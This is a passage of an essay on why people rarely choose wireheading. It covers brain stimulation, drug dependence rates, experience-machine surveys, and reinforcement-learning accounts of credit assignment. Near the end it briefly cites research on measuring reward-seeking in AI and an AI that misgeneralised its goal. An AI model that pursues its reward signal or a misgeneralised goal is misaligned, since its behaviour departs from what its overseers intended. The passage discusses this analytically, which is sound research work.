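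Berridge accepts that liking can fade in this way, but thinks wanting grows at the same time because the dopamine system becomes more sensitive to the drug and its cues. He thinks addicts take the drug because they are drawn to it, whereas Koob and Le Moal think they take it to escape how they feel without it. Both accounts predict that addicts will take more of the drug and enjoy it less, so we can't use that pattern to choose between them.

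It is less clear that electrical stimulation produces tolerance as drugs do. The rat that pressed a lever for 20 days showed no sign of losing interest. The lowest current that rats will work for stays steady from day to day when they aren't given drugs, which is the only reason researchers can use it to measure the effects of cocaine. A perfect electrode might therefore avoid much of the tolerance that drugs cause, though a steady willingness to press doesn't show that the pleasure is steady.

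The last obstacle is surgery. Implanting electrodes deep in the brain causes bleeding in what is usually estimated as one or two patients in a hundred, and infection is more common. The operation costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the stimulator's batteries need replacing. Pallikaras and Shizgal conclude that the cost and expertise involved rule it out as a large-scale treatment even for depression, which affects some 280 million adults. These obstacles are enough to explain why nobody has an electrode implanted for pleasure, but not why people also refuse in a thought experiment where the operation is safe and free.

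### Drugs as partial stimulation

Drugs don't require surgery, but they are imprecise. Heroin acts on the same kind of receptor that produces liking in the hotspots, but it also reaches the coldspots. Cocaine mainly slows the removal of dopamine, which ought to increase wanting more than pleasure, yet users describe euphoria. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that people may mistake intense wanting for pleasure, or that cocaine may indirectly release the brain's own opioids. Either way, the lift in mood from stimulants is brief, which is one reason they haven't worked on their own as a treatment for depression.

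If drugs are partial wireheading, the share of users who become dependent roughly indicates how many people such wireheading captures. James Anthony and colleagues published the standard comparison in 1994, using a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a larger survey and a different calculation to estimate a user's chance of ever becoming dependent.

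| Drug | Users already dependent at some point (Anthony, 1994) | Estimated lifetime chance (Lopez-Quintero, 2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 23% | Not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 8.9% |

The two nicotine figures differ so much partly because the later survey included only people who had smoked at least about 100 cigarettes, which left out those who tried a few and stopped. The 2026 review *How adolescent cannabis use reshapes the developing brain* repeats the later estimates for nicotine, alcohol and cannabis. It also cites a finding that 3.9% of new cannabis users were dependent within about a year.

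Most people who try heroin or cocaine don't become dependent, and dependence often passes. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* reports that between 10% and 30% of recent drinkers aged 15 to 24 met the criteria for alcohol dependence, and that the share fell almost steadily with age. These figures describe people who chose to try each drug, so we can't infer from them what would happen if everyone did. People who try heroin are presumably more willing than average to take risks with drugs, so the rate of dependence might be lower among everyone else.

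In the table, a larger share of tobacco users than heroin users become dependent, although hardly anyone would describe a cigarette as more blissful than heroin. Part of the reason must be that cigarettes are legal, cheap and easy to smoke twenty times a day. The ranking also fits Berridge's view that a drug can create a strong habit of wanting with rather little liking.

### Sweetness and company against drugs

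Laboratory animals usually take drugs in a box with nothing else to do. In 2007, Magalie Lenoir and colleagues instead let rats choose, eight times a day, between a dose of cocaine into a vein and 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats weren't hungry or thirsty, and saccharin has no calories, yet 94% of them preferred the sweetened water. Neither larger doses of cocaine nor a history of taking increasing amounts of it changed this preference.

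In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues offered rats a choice between a drug and a minute with another rat. Almost all chose company over methamphetamine or heroin, including the rats that had scored highest on addiction criteria adapted for rats. They took the drug more often if the researchers delayed the other rat's arrival or paired the visit with a shock.

These results suggest that drugs are weak competitors when something better is close at hand. But several findings count against taking them as a general rule:

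- Thomas Aigner and Robert Balster let rhesus monkeys choose between cocaine and food every 15 minutes for eight days in 1978. The monkeys chose cocaine almost every time and lost weight.
- Lenoir's own laboratory later found that rats shift towards cocaine when they have to choose while still under its influence, apparently because cocaine suppresses their appetite for sweetness.
- Eric Augier and colleagues reported in 2018 that about 15% of their rats went on choosing alcohol over a sweet drink. This is close to the share of human drinkers who become dependent.

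The format of the choice also matters, because a rat that can have only one option per trial can end up choosing company nearly every time even if it only slightly prefers it. The drug then looks worthless when the rat may value it almost as much. Still, a rat should strongly prefer a device that stimulated reward in full to saccharin. Rats apparently don't show this preference for cocaine, at least when sober, which supports treating drugs as partial stimulation. We therefore can't infer from the moderate rates of dependence in the table how people would respond to full stimulation.

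### Do more people use it when it gets easier?

If difficulty holds people back, drug use should rise as drugs become cheaper, stronger and more convenient, and to some extent it does. In rich countries, a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts smoking by about 4%. Lee Robins interviewed American soldiers after they returned from Vietnam, where they had been able to buy cheap, very pure heroin. About a third had tried it there, and about a fifth had become addicted to opiates. Heroin was expensive and hard to find in the United States. Only about 5% of the addicted men became addicted again in their first year back, although about half had used opiates at least once since returning. The men had also left a war, so price and scarcity may not explain the whole drop in addiction.

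Doctors training in anaesthesia have about the easiest access to powerful drugs of anyone. They handle pure opioids every day and know how to inject them safely. David Warner and colleagues traced 44,612 American trainees between 1975 and 2009 and found evidence of a substance use disorder during training in 384, or 0.9%. Some cases surely went undetected, but even if the true figure was several times higher, nearly all of these trainees worked beside the drugs for years without becoming addicted. Difficulty of access can't explain this, but it might be explained by the drugs' failure to stimulate reward in full, along with fear of consequences such as losing a career.

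Focused ultrasound could soon offer a better test. Without surgery, it sends sound waves through the skull to converge on a small target deep in the brain. In 2025 Ali Rezai and colleagues at West Virginia University reported on eight people with severe opioid addiction who received one 20-minute session aimed at the nucleus accumbens. Their craving for opioids fell by about 90% and was still low three months later. The study had no comparison group, so expectation may account for some of the change. Elsa Fouragnan's team at the University of Plymouth aimed ultrasound at the same region in healthy volunteers, who became more likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded.

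So far, ultrasound in this region seems to change craving and learning rather than produce bliss. Experimenters decide when to switch it on, and no one appears to have let volunteers control it themselves. If ultrasound can be made pleasant, it would remove the need for surgery and much of the cost, and the third explanation would then predict many enthusiastic users.

Some people can already produce intense pleasure without a device. Buddhist texts describe the jhanas, a series of states that a meditator enters by concentrating steadily, often on a pleasant feeling in the body. The first brings rapture. In 2013 Michael Hagerty and colleagues scanned an experienced practitioner who reported extreme joy in these states, and found increased activity in his nucleus accumbens. They considered three ways he might have been stimulating his reward system externally and rejected all three. The scan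 is weak evidence of how much pleasure he felt, and probably weaker than his own report, because there was only one subject and the nucleus accumbens is also active in wanting.

Learning the jhanas usually takes long practice, so it is no surprise that few people bother. For those who have learned them, the pleasure is free, legal and always available, yet they don't generally starve or neglect their families for it. The traditional sequence leads away from rapture, through quieter contentment, to a calm in which pleasure has faded altogether, and practitioners commonly describe the later states as preferable. This is hard to explain if lack of access is the only reason people don't wirehead. But the meditators are a small and unusual group, and most of them learned the technique from teachers who warned them not to become attached to it.

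## Do people value contact with reality for its own sake?

A person might refuse a pleasure electrode because it would crowd out friends, work and meals. They may not care about reality at all, and only prefer a varied life to a single unvarying sensation. Robert Nozick's experience machine simulates a varied life, so someone who refuses it needs a different reason.

### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines people choosing two years of experiences at a time from a large library. After each two years in the tank, they come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose again. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

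Nozick thinks readers will refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gives three explanations. People want to do certain things, and they want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. People also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. And many want to stay open to contact with something deeper than a world other people have made up.

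Nozick then imagines machines that would supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine could make someone brave and kind before they entered the tank, and a result machine could bring about whatever they would have achieved outside it. He finds these machines disturbing too, because they would live people's lives for them.

In 1989 Nozick revised his experience machine thought experiment so that the choice is for the rest of one's life, friendly aliens provide the machines, and users forget that they entered. He adds that few parents would wish their child a happy life that depended on deceptions the child never discovered, such as an unfaithful spouse and friends who secretly sneered. But he doesn't object to an occasional visit to the machine.

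Refusing Nozick's experience machine is better evidence that people value reality than refusing an electrode, because the machine keeps the appearance of friends and projects and the electrode does not. The evidence is imperfect, since the machine also cuts its user off from other people, and someone might refuse it for that reason. Nozick finds a shared machine, which gives everyone a matching piece of the same illusion, less objectionable but still objectionable.

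He also insists that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", which is a claim about what is good for people. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, separate two psychological claims that philosophers often confuse with it: that most people say they prefer reality, and that reality matters to them for its own sake. Whether this preference guides what people do is another question. To explain why people don't wirehead, we need to know what they care about and whether they act on it, but not whether they are right.

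### How many people refuse

The philosopher Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 story about the experience machine to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013).

Most professional philosophers also say they would not enter the experience machine. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, including whether they would enter it. Of the 1,642 who answered that question, 77% said no or leaned that way, 13% said yes, and the rest gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the editors wonder whether they should have asked what is rational instead of what respondents would do.

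The philosophers' answers may be no more reliable than anyone else's. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether training protects philosophers from the biases that affect other people's answers, and found evidence that it does not. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the thought experiment. Most of them also first learned of the experience machine as a textbook refutation of hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well.

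In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with a pill. Buscicchi reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* that 29% of their respondents accepted a short version of the machine, while 53% accepted the pill. He objects that the two aren't comparable, since the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. People who take it stay in touch with their situation, though their feelings no longer suit it.

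That objection is fair if the aim is to test hedonism, but the pill is closer to wireheading than the machine is, because a wirehead can still know where he is. If about half of people would accept pleasure on these terms, a dislike of illusion can't be the only thing that keeps people from wireheading. Nozick's other two explanations, that people want to do things and to be a certain kind of person, apply more directly, because someone who only presses a button isn't writing a novel or being kind to anyone. Neither explanation would be a reason to refuse a pill that left its user free to do both.

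K. Inglis's 2021 survey comes closest to testing attitudes to pure wireheading. She described a machine that gives a constant high like that of heroin, without any simulated world, and a future in which every sentient being is attached to one. Only 5.3% of respondents agreed that this was a good future that we should try to bring about. It was the first such study at a Chinese university, and no broader comparison between countries appears to have followed by 2026. The low figure may be weak evidence about individual choice, because people can disapprove of a future in which everybody does something and still be willing to do it themselves.

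### Attachment to the life one already has

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that a Mr Smith comes to their door and tells them, "Your brain has been plugged by error into an experience machine" (quoted in the McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine*, 2022). The students, in groups of 24, could choose to leave the machine or stay in it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for three versions of the story, each with a different life outside the machine.

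| What real life would be | Would return to reality |
|---|---|
| Not described | 54% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality above all else, nearly all of them would have chosen to leave in every version. De Brigard concludes that people are averse to giving up the life they have had so far, whether virtual or real. Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are, and it is reasonably well established in other decisions. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with about 300 Americans in each of two experiments, found strong support for it in three of four classic tests.

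The groups were very small. With 24 respondents, a result of 54% is compatible with anything from about 35% to 72% in the wider population. The 13% figure is also often cited without the context it needs. Buscicchi compares it with the 84% who refuse Nozick's machine, but doesn't mention that reality was a prison in the version that produced the 13%.

The Monaco result is the most revealing because half the students stayed in the machine, even though leaving seems to offer more pleasure as well as more reality. Neither hedonism nor a love of reality predicts that, but attachment to familiar people and places does. Weijers mentions another version, in which De Brigard stressed that life outside was nothing like the life participants had known, and 59% stayed in the machine.

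Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeats Weijers's objection that De Brigard's story reverses the status quo bias instead of removing it. The story makes the machine the status quo, so the bias favours staying in. Weijers tried to balance the two sides with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Respondents had to say which life would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on everyone else. About 55% of 77 students chose the machine.

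Weijers's 2018 conference talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks the difference between this result and the 16% who accepted Nozick's machine into steps. Removing irrelevant details from the story, while respondents still chose for themselves, raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Having them choose for a stranger added 12 points, and giving the stranger a history split evenly between machine and reality added another 12. Weijers had argued earlier, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people refuse. In the later figures, the split history, which was designed to neutralise that bias, raised acceptance less than removing irrelevant details did, though choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too.

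About 45% of participants wanted Boris to live in reality, even though the machine would make him much happier and half the life he knew had already been in it. A preference for the status quo can't easily explain this.

Weijers's surveys also roughly test Nozick's claim that people want to do things, not just experience doing them. In a 2011 version, people inside the machine really made their own decisions, and 75 of 124 respondents (60%) chose the machine for Boris. In the later version, people inside only seemed to make their own decisions, and 55% chose it. Nozick would expect a drop, but this one is small enough to be chance, and the two groups answered in different years.

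Status quo bias is a serious rival to the three proposed reasons why people don't wirehead, though a philosopher asking what is good for people would want to remove its influence. Someone might turn down a wire simply because they would turn down any drastic and permanent change. This caution would not protect a person who woke up with the wire already in place, and might even lead them to keep it.

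### Doubts about the machine

Many people who refuse the machine seem to imagine a worse one than the thought experiment describes. Some worry that it will break down, and others don't believe it could deliver the promised happiness. Buscicchi reports that 34% of those who refused in Weijers's survey gave reasons like these. In Löhr's study, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario in some way, as did 39% of the non-philosophers who chose it.

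Some philosophers doubt that the experience machine could work as described. Ben Bramble argued in 2016 that it could not provide the pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence was too primitive to simulate conversation and facial expressions. Christopher Belshaw argued in 2014 that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to write as well as Proust would find it odd, so the machine would have to alter their mind so much that they might no longer be the same person. Buscicchi replies that both change the thought experiment, which stipulates that the machine works and that you are the one who benefits.

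People may not believe what a thought experiment stipulates, but we can estimate how much these doubts matter. If 34% of the 66 students who refused were doubters, about 44 students refused for some other reason. Without the doubters, 44 of the remaining 57 students (77%) still refused. The doubts therefore explain some refusals in this sample, but well under half. This estimate takes the students' stated reasons at face value, and Weijers warns that people may invent a reason afterwards for a gut reaction.

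He also set aside about 10% of the refusals as products of an overactive imagination, including those of students who called the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi thinks this is unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it. Buscicchi seems right about the students who called it unnatural, but those who found it scary may have been worried about the tank and the electrodes, and might not mind an illusion produced some other way.

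### Duties to others

Some people refuse to plug in because somebody needs them. Buscicchi quotes one of the philosophers Löhr surveyed, who wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Nozick tried to rule out this reason by letting everyone plug in, but respondents still cite their families. In 2011 Basil Smith argued that relationships also distort De Brigard's results, because a person who leaves the machine would have to start again among strangers.

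Weijers tested whether relationships affect American adults' views on entering an experience machine. In his new story, set in 2062, respondents have already tried a machine that gives vastly more enjoyable experiences, free of illness and disability. Each machine serves one person, so everyone else inside it is simulated. He told respondents to ignore the effects on their families, and 42% of 140 people said they should accept a permanent place. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact again, though the respondent's machine would supply enhanced versions of them. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

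The 26-point difference shows how much of the apparent preference for reality is a preference for particular people. It doesn't show that duty was the reason, because the addition removes both the obligation to look after one's family and the chance of seeing them. The 32% who still refused are stronger evidence that people value reality for its own sake. They turned down a happier life with convincing copies of the people they love, even though refusing would not bring the real people back.

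Philosophers want to exclude concern for other people because they are asking what makes a life good for the person who lives it, but an explanation of why people don't wirehead should include that concern. A father who won't leave his son for a simulated one cares how his actual son is doing, so what really happens matters to him, though he may have no interest in reality as an abstract good. The contact with reality that most people value is probably contact with a few dozen people and a handful of projects.

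### Two lives that feel the same

In *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016), the philosopher Eden Lin uses the story differently. Nozick asks people to compare their own life with a more pleasant one in a tank, so the answer depends on how much more pleasant it is and how they feel about living in a tank. Lin compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, only one of which is in touch with reality. If the real one is better, something other than experience must make it better. This comparison doesn't require anyone to imagine plugging in or giving up a familiar life.

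In a 2017 survey, Rowland rewrote the story of Boris so that both lives would be equally long and equally happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Buscicchi thinks this mistake severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that respondents also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most described reality as mattering in itself. Indifferent people would also presumably have split about evenly between the two boxes.

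A harder problem for both Lin and Rowland is that people give up no pleasure by choosing reality in these comparisons. Suppose a hedonist is 99% sure that only pleasure matters, but thinks reality would add 10 points to a life if it did matter. The expected gain from choosing reality is 1% of 10, or 0.1 points, which is enough to settle a choice between two equally pleasant lives but not enough to outweigh even one extra point of pleasure from the machine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that a real life also does some good to other people, so respondents may be rating it as the more admirable of the two.

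The surveys fit together better if people treat simulated pleasures as worth less than real ones without treating them as worthless. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy describes this as an illusion cost, a discount on whatever a simulation provides. As a formula:

value of a simulated life = (1 − d) × its pleasure

Suppose the discount on simulated pleasure, d, is 10% and a real life contains 100 units of pleasure. A simulated life with the same pleasure counts as 90, so the person chooses reality, like nearly everyone in Rowland's survey. A simulated life with 150 units counts as 135, so the same person chooses the machine, like the majority in Weijers's survey. Rowland proposes much the same explanation and adds that it accounts for why De Brigard's students were so much keener to avoid prison than Monaco.

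The formula also implies that Lin's comparison is weak evidence about wireheading. When the two lives feel equally good, any discount above zero favours reality. But if a wire made life ten times as pleasant, a person would need a discount of more than 90% to refuse it on these grounds. Some people may discount that heavily, or may refuse to trade contact with reality for any amount of pleasure. The three students out of 24 who chose prison over the machine might be examples, but most respondents seem willing to trade.

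Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, says hedonists use such results to argue that there is no widespread intuition in favour of reality. They are right that most people don't prefer reality regardless of what they would have to give up for it. But hedonism, as a description of what people care about, implies that people don't value an experience any less for being unreal, and the explanations that Rowland collected count against that.

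### Was the taste for reality learned from pleasure?

Matthew Silverstein, defending hedonism in 2000, accepted that people want to stay in reality but argued that pleasure determines how this and all our other desires form. On his account, people come to want the truth because those who keep track of the facts usually end up happier. They still want it in the imaginary case of an experience machine, where it would make them less happy. If he is right, their refusal to plug in is not evidence against the idea that pleasure is what counts.

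Buscicchi argues that the answer depends on whether psychological hedonism, the theory that only pleasure ultimately motivates people, is true. He says the experience machine looks like a counterexample because people knowingly choose the less pleasant option. To defend the theory, a hedonist has to suppose that an unconscious desire for pleasure leads people to turn pleasure down. He finds a weaker version plausible, in which people refuse partly because the thought of being plugged in distresses them now, much as they put off going to the dentist.

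Even if Silverstein is right about where the desire for contact with reality came from, it need not be a desire for pleasure. A woman might take up the piano to please her parents and still play thirty years after their deaths because she loves the music. If a desire for reality began as a means to pleasure but now makes someone refuse pleasure, it has become one of their learned values and explains the refusal. How a brain that learns from reward could come to hold such a value is a separate problem. Silverstein's argument weakens the inference from what people want to what is good for them much more than it weakens the claim that they want contact with reality.

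### From answers to choices

All of this evidence comes from asking people about a hypothetical machine. Smith objected that survey respondents can't take on the state of mind of someone who really faces such a choice. Buscicchi replies that this is an advantage, since people make more rational judgements when their emotions aren't involved. That reply works for philosophers who want considered judgements about value, but it doesn't help explain why people don't wirehead, because that depends on what they would do if they could really use the machine.

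Even in hypothetical cases, people don't always choose what they judge to be best. Löhr notes that some respondents who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. If they thought reality was worth more than the pleasure on offer, they would presumably want the stranger to choose reality too. They may think the machine is the better choice but be unable to face entering it.

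Unhappiness also seems to matter. Among Weijers's 140 American respondents, people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more likely to accept the machine, as were people more interested in virtual reality. Weijers tested many predictors without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance. But we would expect the link with depression if people weigh reality against how their life feels, since someone with a miserable life has less to lose by leaving it.

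In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard points to people who already find meaning and fulfilment in simulated surroundings, such as the online world Second Life. Their choices are valuable evidence because they are actual choices, but Second Life is much milder than Nozick's machine. Its users know that it is virtual, meet other real people there, and log off to do other things. Nozick would not object, since he accepts such pleasures in limited doses. The users' behaviour suggests that people don't mind simulation much when their friendships are real and they can stop whenever they like.

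In Nozick's later version of the experience machine, a preference for reality can only affect the decision to enter, because users forget having gone in and so would never have a reason to leave. Wireheads, however, could know about the wire and still prefer the real world in principle. Surveys about the experience machine can't show whether that preference would be strong enough to make them switch off the current.

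## How can a brain trained by reward come to refuse reward?

A father who won't leave his son for a simulated one is turning down reward, even though reward helped train his brain to care about the boy. The usual explanation is that reward strengthens only what someone has already thought or done, so it hasn't trained him to want an electrode he has never tried. When he considers trying it, he judges the plan by what he cares about now, so he sees becoming a man who presses a button all day as a loss.

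### Credit for what came before

Credit assignment is the process by which a reward changes the thoughts and actions that preceded it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner gives the example of going for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that seeing the friends would be fun and that the pizza shop was nearby, so they become more likely in similar situations. None of those thoughts was about reward, so the person hasn't become any keener on reward itself.

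Another diner might think that this pizza is going to set off his reward circuits. That thought would then get credit, and he would become a little more interested in reward for its own sake, which Turner regards as a path to wireheading. But even this diner had to think about where the shop was, and that thought gets some of the credit too.

The brain seems to assign credit crudely. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI that worked like a human brain might behave, suggests that to a first approximation the credit goes to whatever thought is active at the time. He repeats a story told by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and attributed them to love. Later that evening she found she was coming down with flu.

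A rule like this can credit the wrong thing, but it can't credit an action that someone has never taken. Byrnes, who has never tried cocaine, is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels mostly indifferent when he imagines taking it. He points out that people get addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it.

### The electrode in numbers

Suppose an agent chooses once a day between ordinary life, which brings a reward of 1, and an electrode, which brings 10. It has lived an ordinary life for long enough to have learned a value estimate of 1 for it. It has never used the electrode, so that estimate is still 0. Each day it picks the option with the higher estimate:

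ordinary life 1, electrode 0: the agent chooses ordinary life

Because the agent never activates the electrode, it never gets a prediction error to learn from, and its estimate of the electrode's value is still 0 on the thousandth day.

Now someone else switches the current on once. Leaving out later states for simplicity, the temporal-difference rule gives:

error = 10 − 0 = 10

new value of the electrode = 0 + 10 = 10

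ordinary life 1, electrode 10: the agent chooses the electrode

The agent will go on choosing it, since each further press brings exactly the 10 it now expects.

If the agent adds only a twentieth of each error, its estimate for the electrode is 0.5 after one trial, 0.975 after two and about 1.43 after three. It would still prefer ordinary life after two trials, but would prefer the electrode after the third. This may partly explain why people can often try a drug once or twice without becoming addicted, though a low reward from the drug would have the same effect.

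An agent that sometimes acts at random would discover the electrode on its own. If it picks the untried option on one day in a hundred, the chance that it still hasn't pressed after 500 days is less than 1%. Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods must end up with the most rewarding behaviour available, but Turner argues that the conditions for those proofs don't hold in real life. Suppose the most rewarding drug were on the other side of the world. Under the conditions of the proofs, the drug's value would spread back along the route to the agent's home, and the agent would set off. But an animal that tried every possible action would soon die, so neither people nor sensibly designed robots explore like that.

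Another argument for expecting reward-seekers is that learning keeps whatever brings the most reward, and wanting reward ought to bring the most. Turner replies that learning equally favours wanting anything that coincides with reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Agents that want reward, to reach the goal, or red things will all behave the same way, so training won't favour one over the others.

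### An agent that sees it coming

The agent in the example avoids the electrode because it doesn't know what the electrode does, whereas most people who refuse to wirehead know what they are refusing. Foresight alone would make the agent more likely to press. If it ranked plans by expected reward and someone told it that the electrode gives a reward of 10, it would predict 10 a day for life and start pressing at once. A person who understands what the electrode would do and still refuses must be judging by something besides reward.

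Suppose a mother has learned to care about looking after her daughter, and values each day of doing so at 1. She also cares a little about reward itself, valuing each point at 0.05. One evening, while her daughter is asleep, someone offers her a single session with the electrode. She knows that after one session she would use it all day, every day.

| | Reward | Worth by her present values |
|---|---|---|
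| An ordinary day | 1 | 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.05 |
| An ordinary day with a session in the evening | 11 | 1 + 0.05 × 11 = 1.55 |
| Every day after that | 10 | 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |

If she thought only about tonight, she would accept, because the session would add 0.5 without harming her daughter. But each later day would be worth 0.55 less than an ordinary one, so by tomorrow night she would have lost more than she gained. She refuses, even though accepting would bring her ten times as much reward. After a session she would presumably rank the options differently, but she makes this decision using her current ranking.

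Her refusal depends on how much she cares about reward. If she gives each point of reward a weight of w, an ordinary day is worth 1 + w and a day on the wire is worth 10w. These are equal when w is 1/9, or about 0.11. Someone with a higher w would accept the wire, knowing exactly what would follow. Her refusal also depends on how much reward the wire gives. If it gave 100 points a day, the threshold would fall to about 0.01 and this mother would accept.

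Turner's best guess is that people usually don't wirehead because they learn values, such as caring about dogs, that count against becoming the person they would be on the wire. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes adds that people don't object to every change in what they want. He prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that reversed one day, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A change in someone's values counts as a loss only if they care now about what it would lead them to neglect.

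Foresight can also help people who are already addicted. *Reward Function Design*, also by Byrnes, mentions that some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes them ill if they drink, and that some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. Taking either pill is like lowering the reward from the electrode in the example, so that the next use produces a large negative error. People can do this only if their older values still outweigh the desire to use when it is time to take the pill.

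Someone who can't foresee addiction has no such protection, so Turner advises parents to keep cocaine out of the crib until the child can understand what the drug would do.

### Why reward itself gets little credit

The mother in the example cares twenty times as much about a day with her daughter as about a point of reward. It is not obvious why a brain that learns from reward would end up with weights like these.

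*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains it by imagining an agent with a little demon in its head. The agent understands the world and makes plans to get what it desires. The demon understands nothing, but it can see the reward and it can edit the agent's desires. If the agent desired something at 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire. Since it doesn't know what any desire is about, it adjusts whatever the agent happens to be thinking of. (The demon is the temporal-difference rule in costume.)

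On this account, people can desire only things they have a concept of. Reward is one of those things, like football or friendship, and the thought of it becomes attractive only if the brain credits that thought for a reward. Byrnes gives two main reasons why it gets little credit. One is that the brain mostly credits what comes just before the reward, such as the sight of food, and the reward itself comes slightly too late.

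He calls the other "finders keepers". A child learns early that sweets bring a reward of, say, 1. At fifteen she learns that sweets activate certain neurons in her brain. But sweets already predict the whole reward, so the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the neurons don't become attractive to her. The same effect kept rats from learning about a sound when a light already predicted sugar.

Byrnes therefore expects people to have a weak wireheading drive, meaning that they want more reward if everything else stays equal. An agent with a strong drive would want only reward. He thinks an agent automatically avoids a strong drive as long as something other than reward has ever received credit. That seems true by definition, but a weak drive can still lead to wireheading. With a weight of 0.2, the mother would still care five times as much about a day with her daughter as about a point of reward,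 so her drive would be weak, but she would take the wire.

The effect behind "finders keepers" is well established in animals. It plausibly also explains why people care so little about their own reward signals, but Byrnes supports this mainly with everyday examples.

### The mathematician's pills

A commenter asked Byrnes why a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made him feel he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Byrnes replied that the brain has no built-in reward for proving it. He guessed that mathematicians work on it because they expect it to satisfy their curiosity and win them admiration, which the brain does reward. He then imagined several offers and guessed how a mathematician would respond to each.

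| Offer | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| A pill that leads to the experience of working out something important and winning admiration for it, though not for the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, since he would expect to solve some other problem |
| A pill that gives him a false memory of having proved it | No |
| A pill that produces the same good feeling directly | No |
| The proof, handed over in secret so that he can claim it as his own | Yes, for some people |

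The mathematician refuses the second and third offers for different reasons. The false memory comes with no insight and no admiration, so he finds nothing he wants when he considers it. Only the third offer is a case of wireheading. That pill really would give him the reward, but he turns it down because he has no learned pull towards it, just as Byrnes has none towards cocaine.

The false memory would presumably feel wonderful the next morning, so if the mathematician chose by predicting how he would feel, he should accept it. Byrnes's explanation is that people choose by how attractive a plan seems while they are thinking about it, and that predicting their future feelings is only one of the things that affect this. Byrnes was guessing at the answers, but they agree with the surveys in which people turned down happy lives based on deception.

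Some human rewards also seem to depend on what a person believes. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment, and feels good purely from thinking. Byrnes also thinks that believing a distant friend is suffering is unpleasant in much the same way as seeing it. He uses the example of a large spider to explain why a brain might work this way. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes, which would do little to protect them.

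Byrnes's account could reconcile Carl Shulman, who thinks parents come to care about their actual child through learning from reward, with Tomasik, who attributes that concern to natural selection. If Byrnes is right, selection built a reward signal that responds to beliefs about other people, and learning then attached it to a particular child. This would also make wireheading unattractive when the choice is made, because a mother considering it would feel bad as soon as she pictured her daughter alone in the next room.

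### A mistake or a correct judgement?

Shulman describes human values as a misgeneralisation, in which a learner keeps a goal that fitted the training cases but differs from the training objective elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from AI. A program was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right.

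Shulman told Patel that human values depart from the brain's own reward signal as well as from what evolution favoured. He said that someone with unlimited experience of everything, including wireheading, would eventually learn to wirehead, but nobody has that experience. A value such as protecting one's children fits nearly all of a person's experience so far, and it conflicts with the reward signal only when someone offers them the chance to wirehead. He added that people who refuse are keeping the simpler predictors in their brains away from an experience that would retrain them.

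Turner would not call this a mistake, even by the standards of the training. He thinks reward is best understood as something that changes an agent, not as a goal that the agent could get wrong. The two disagree more about how to describe a refusal than about when to expect one. Both think that people can refuse before the first session but would probably lose the ability afterwards.

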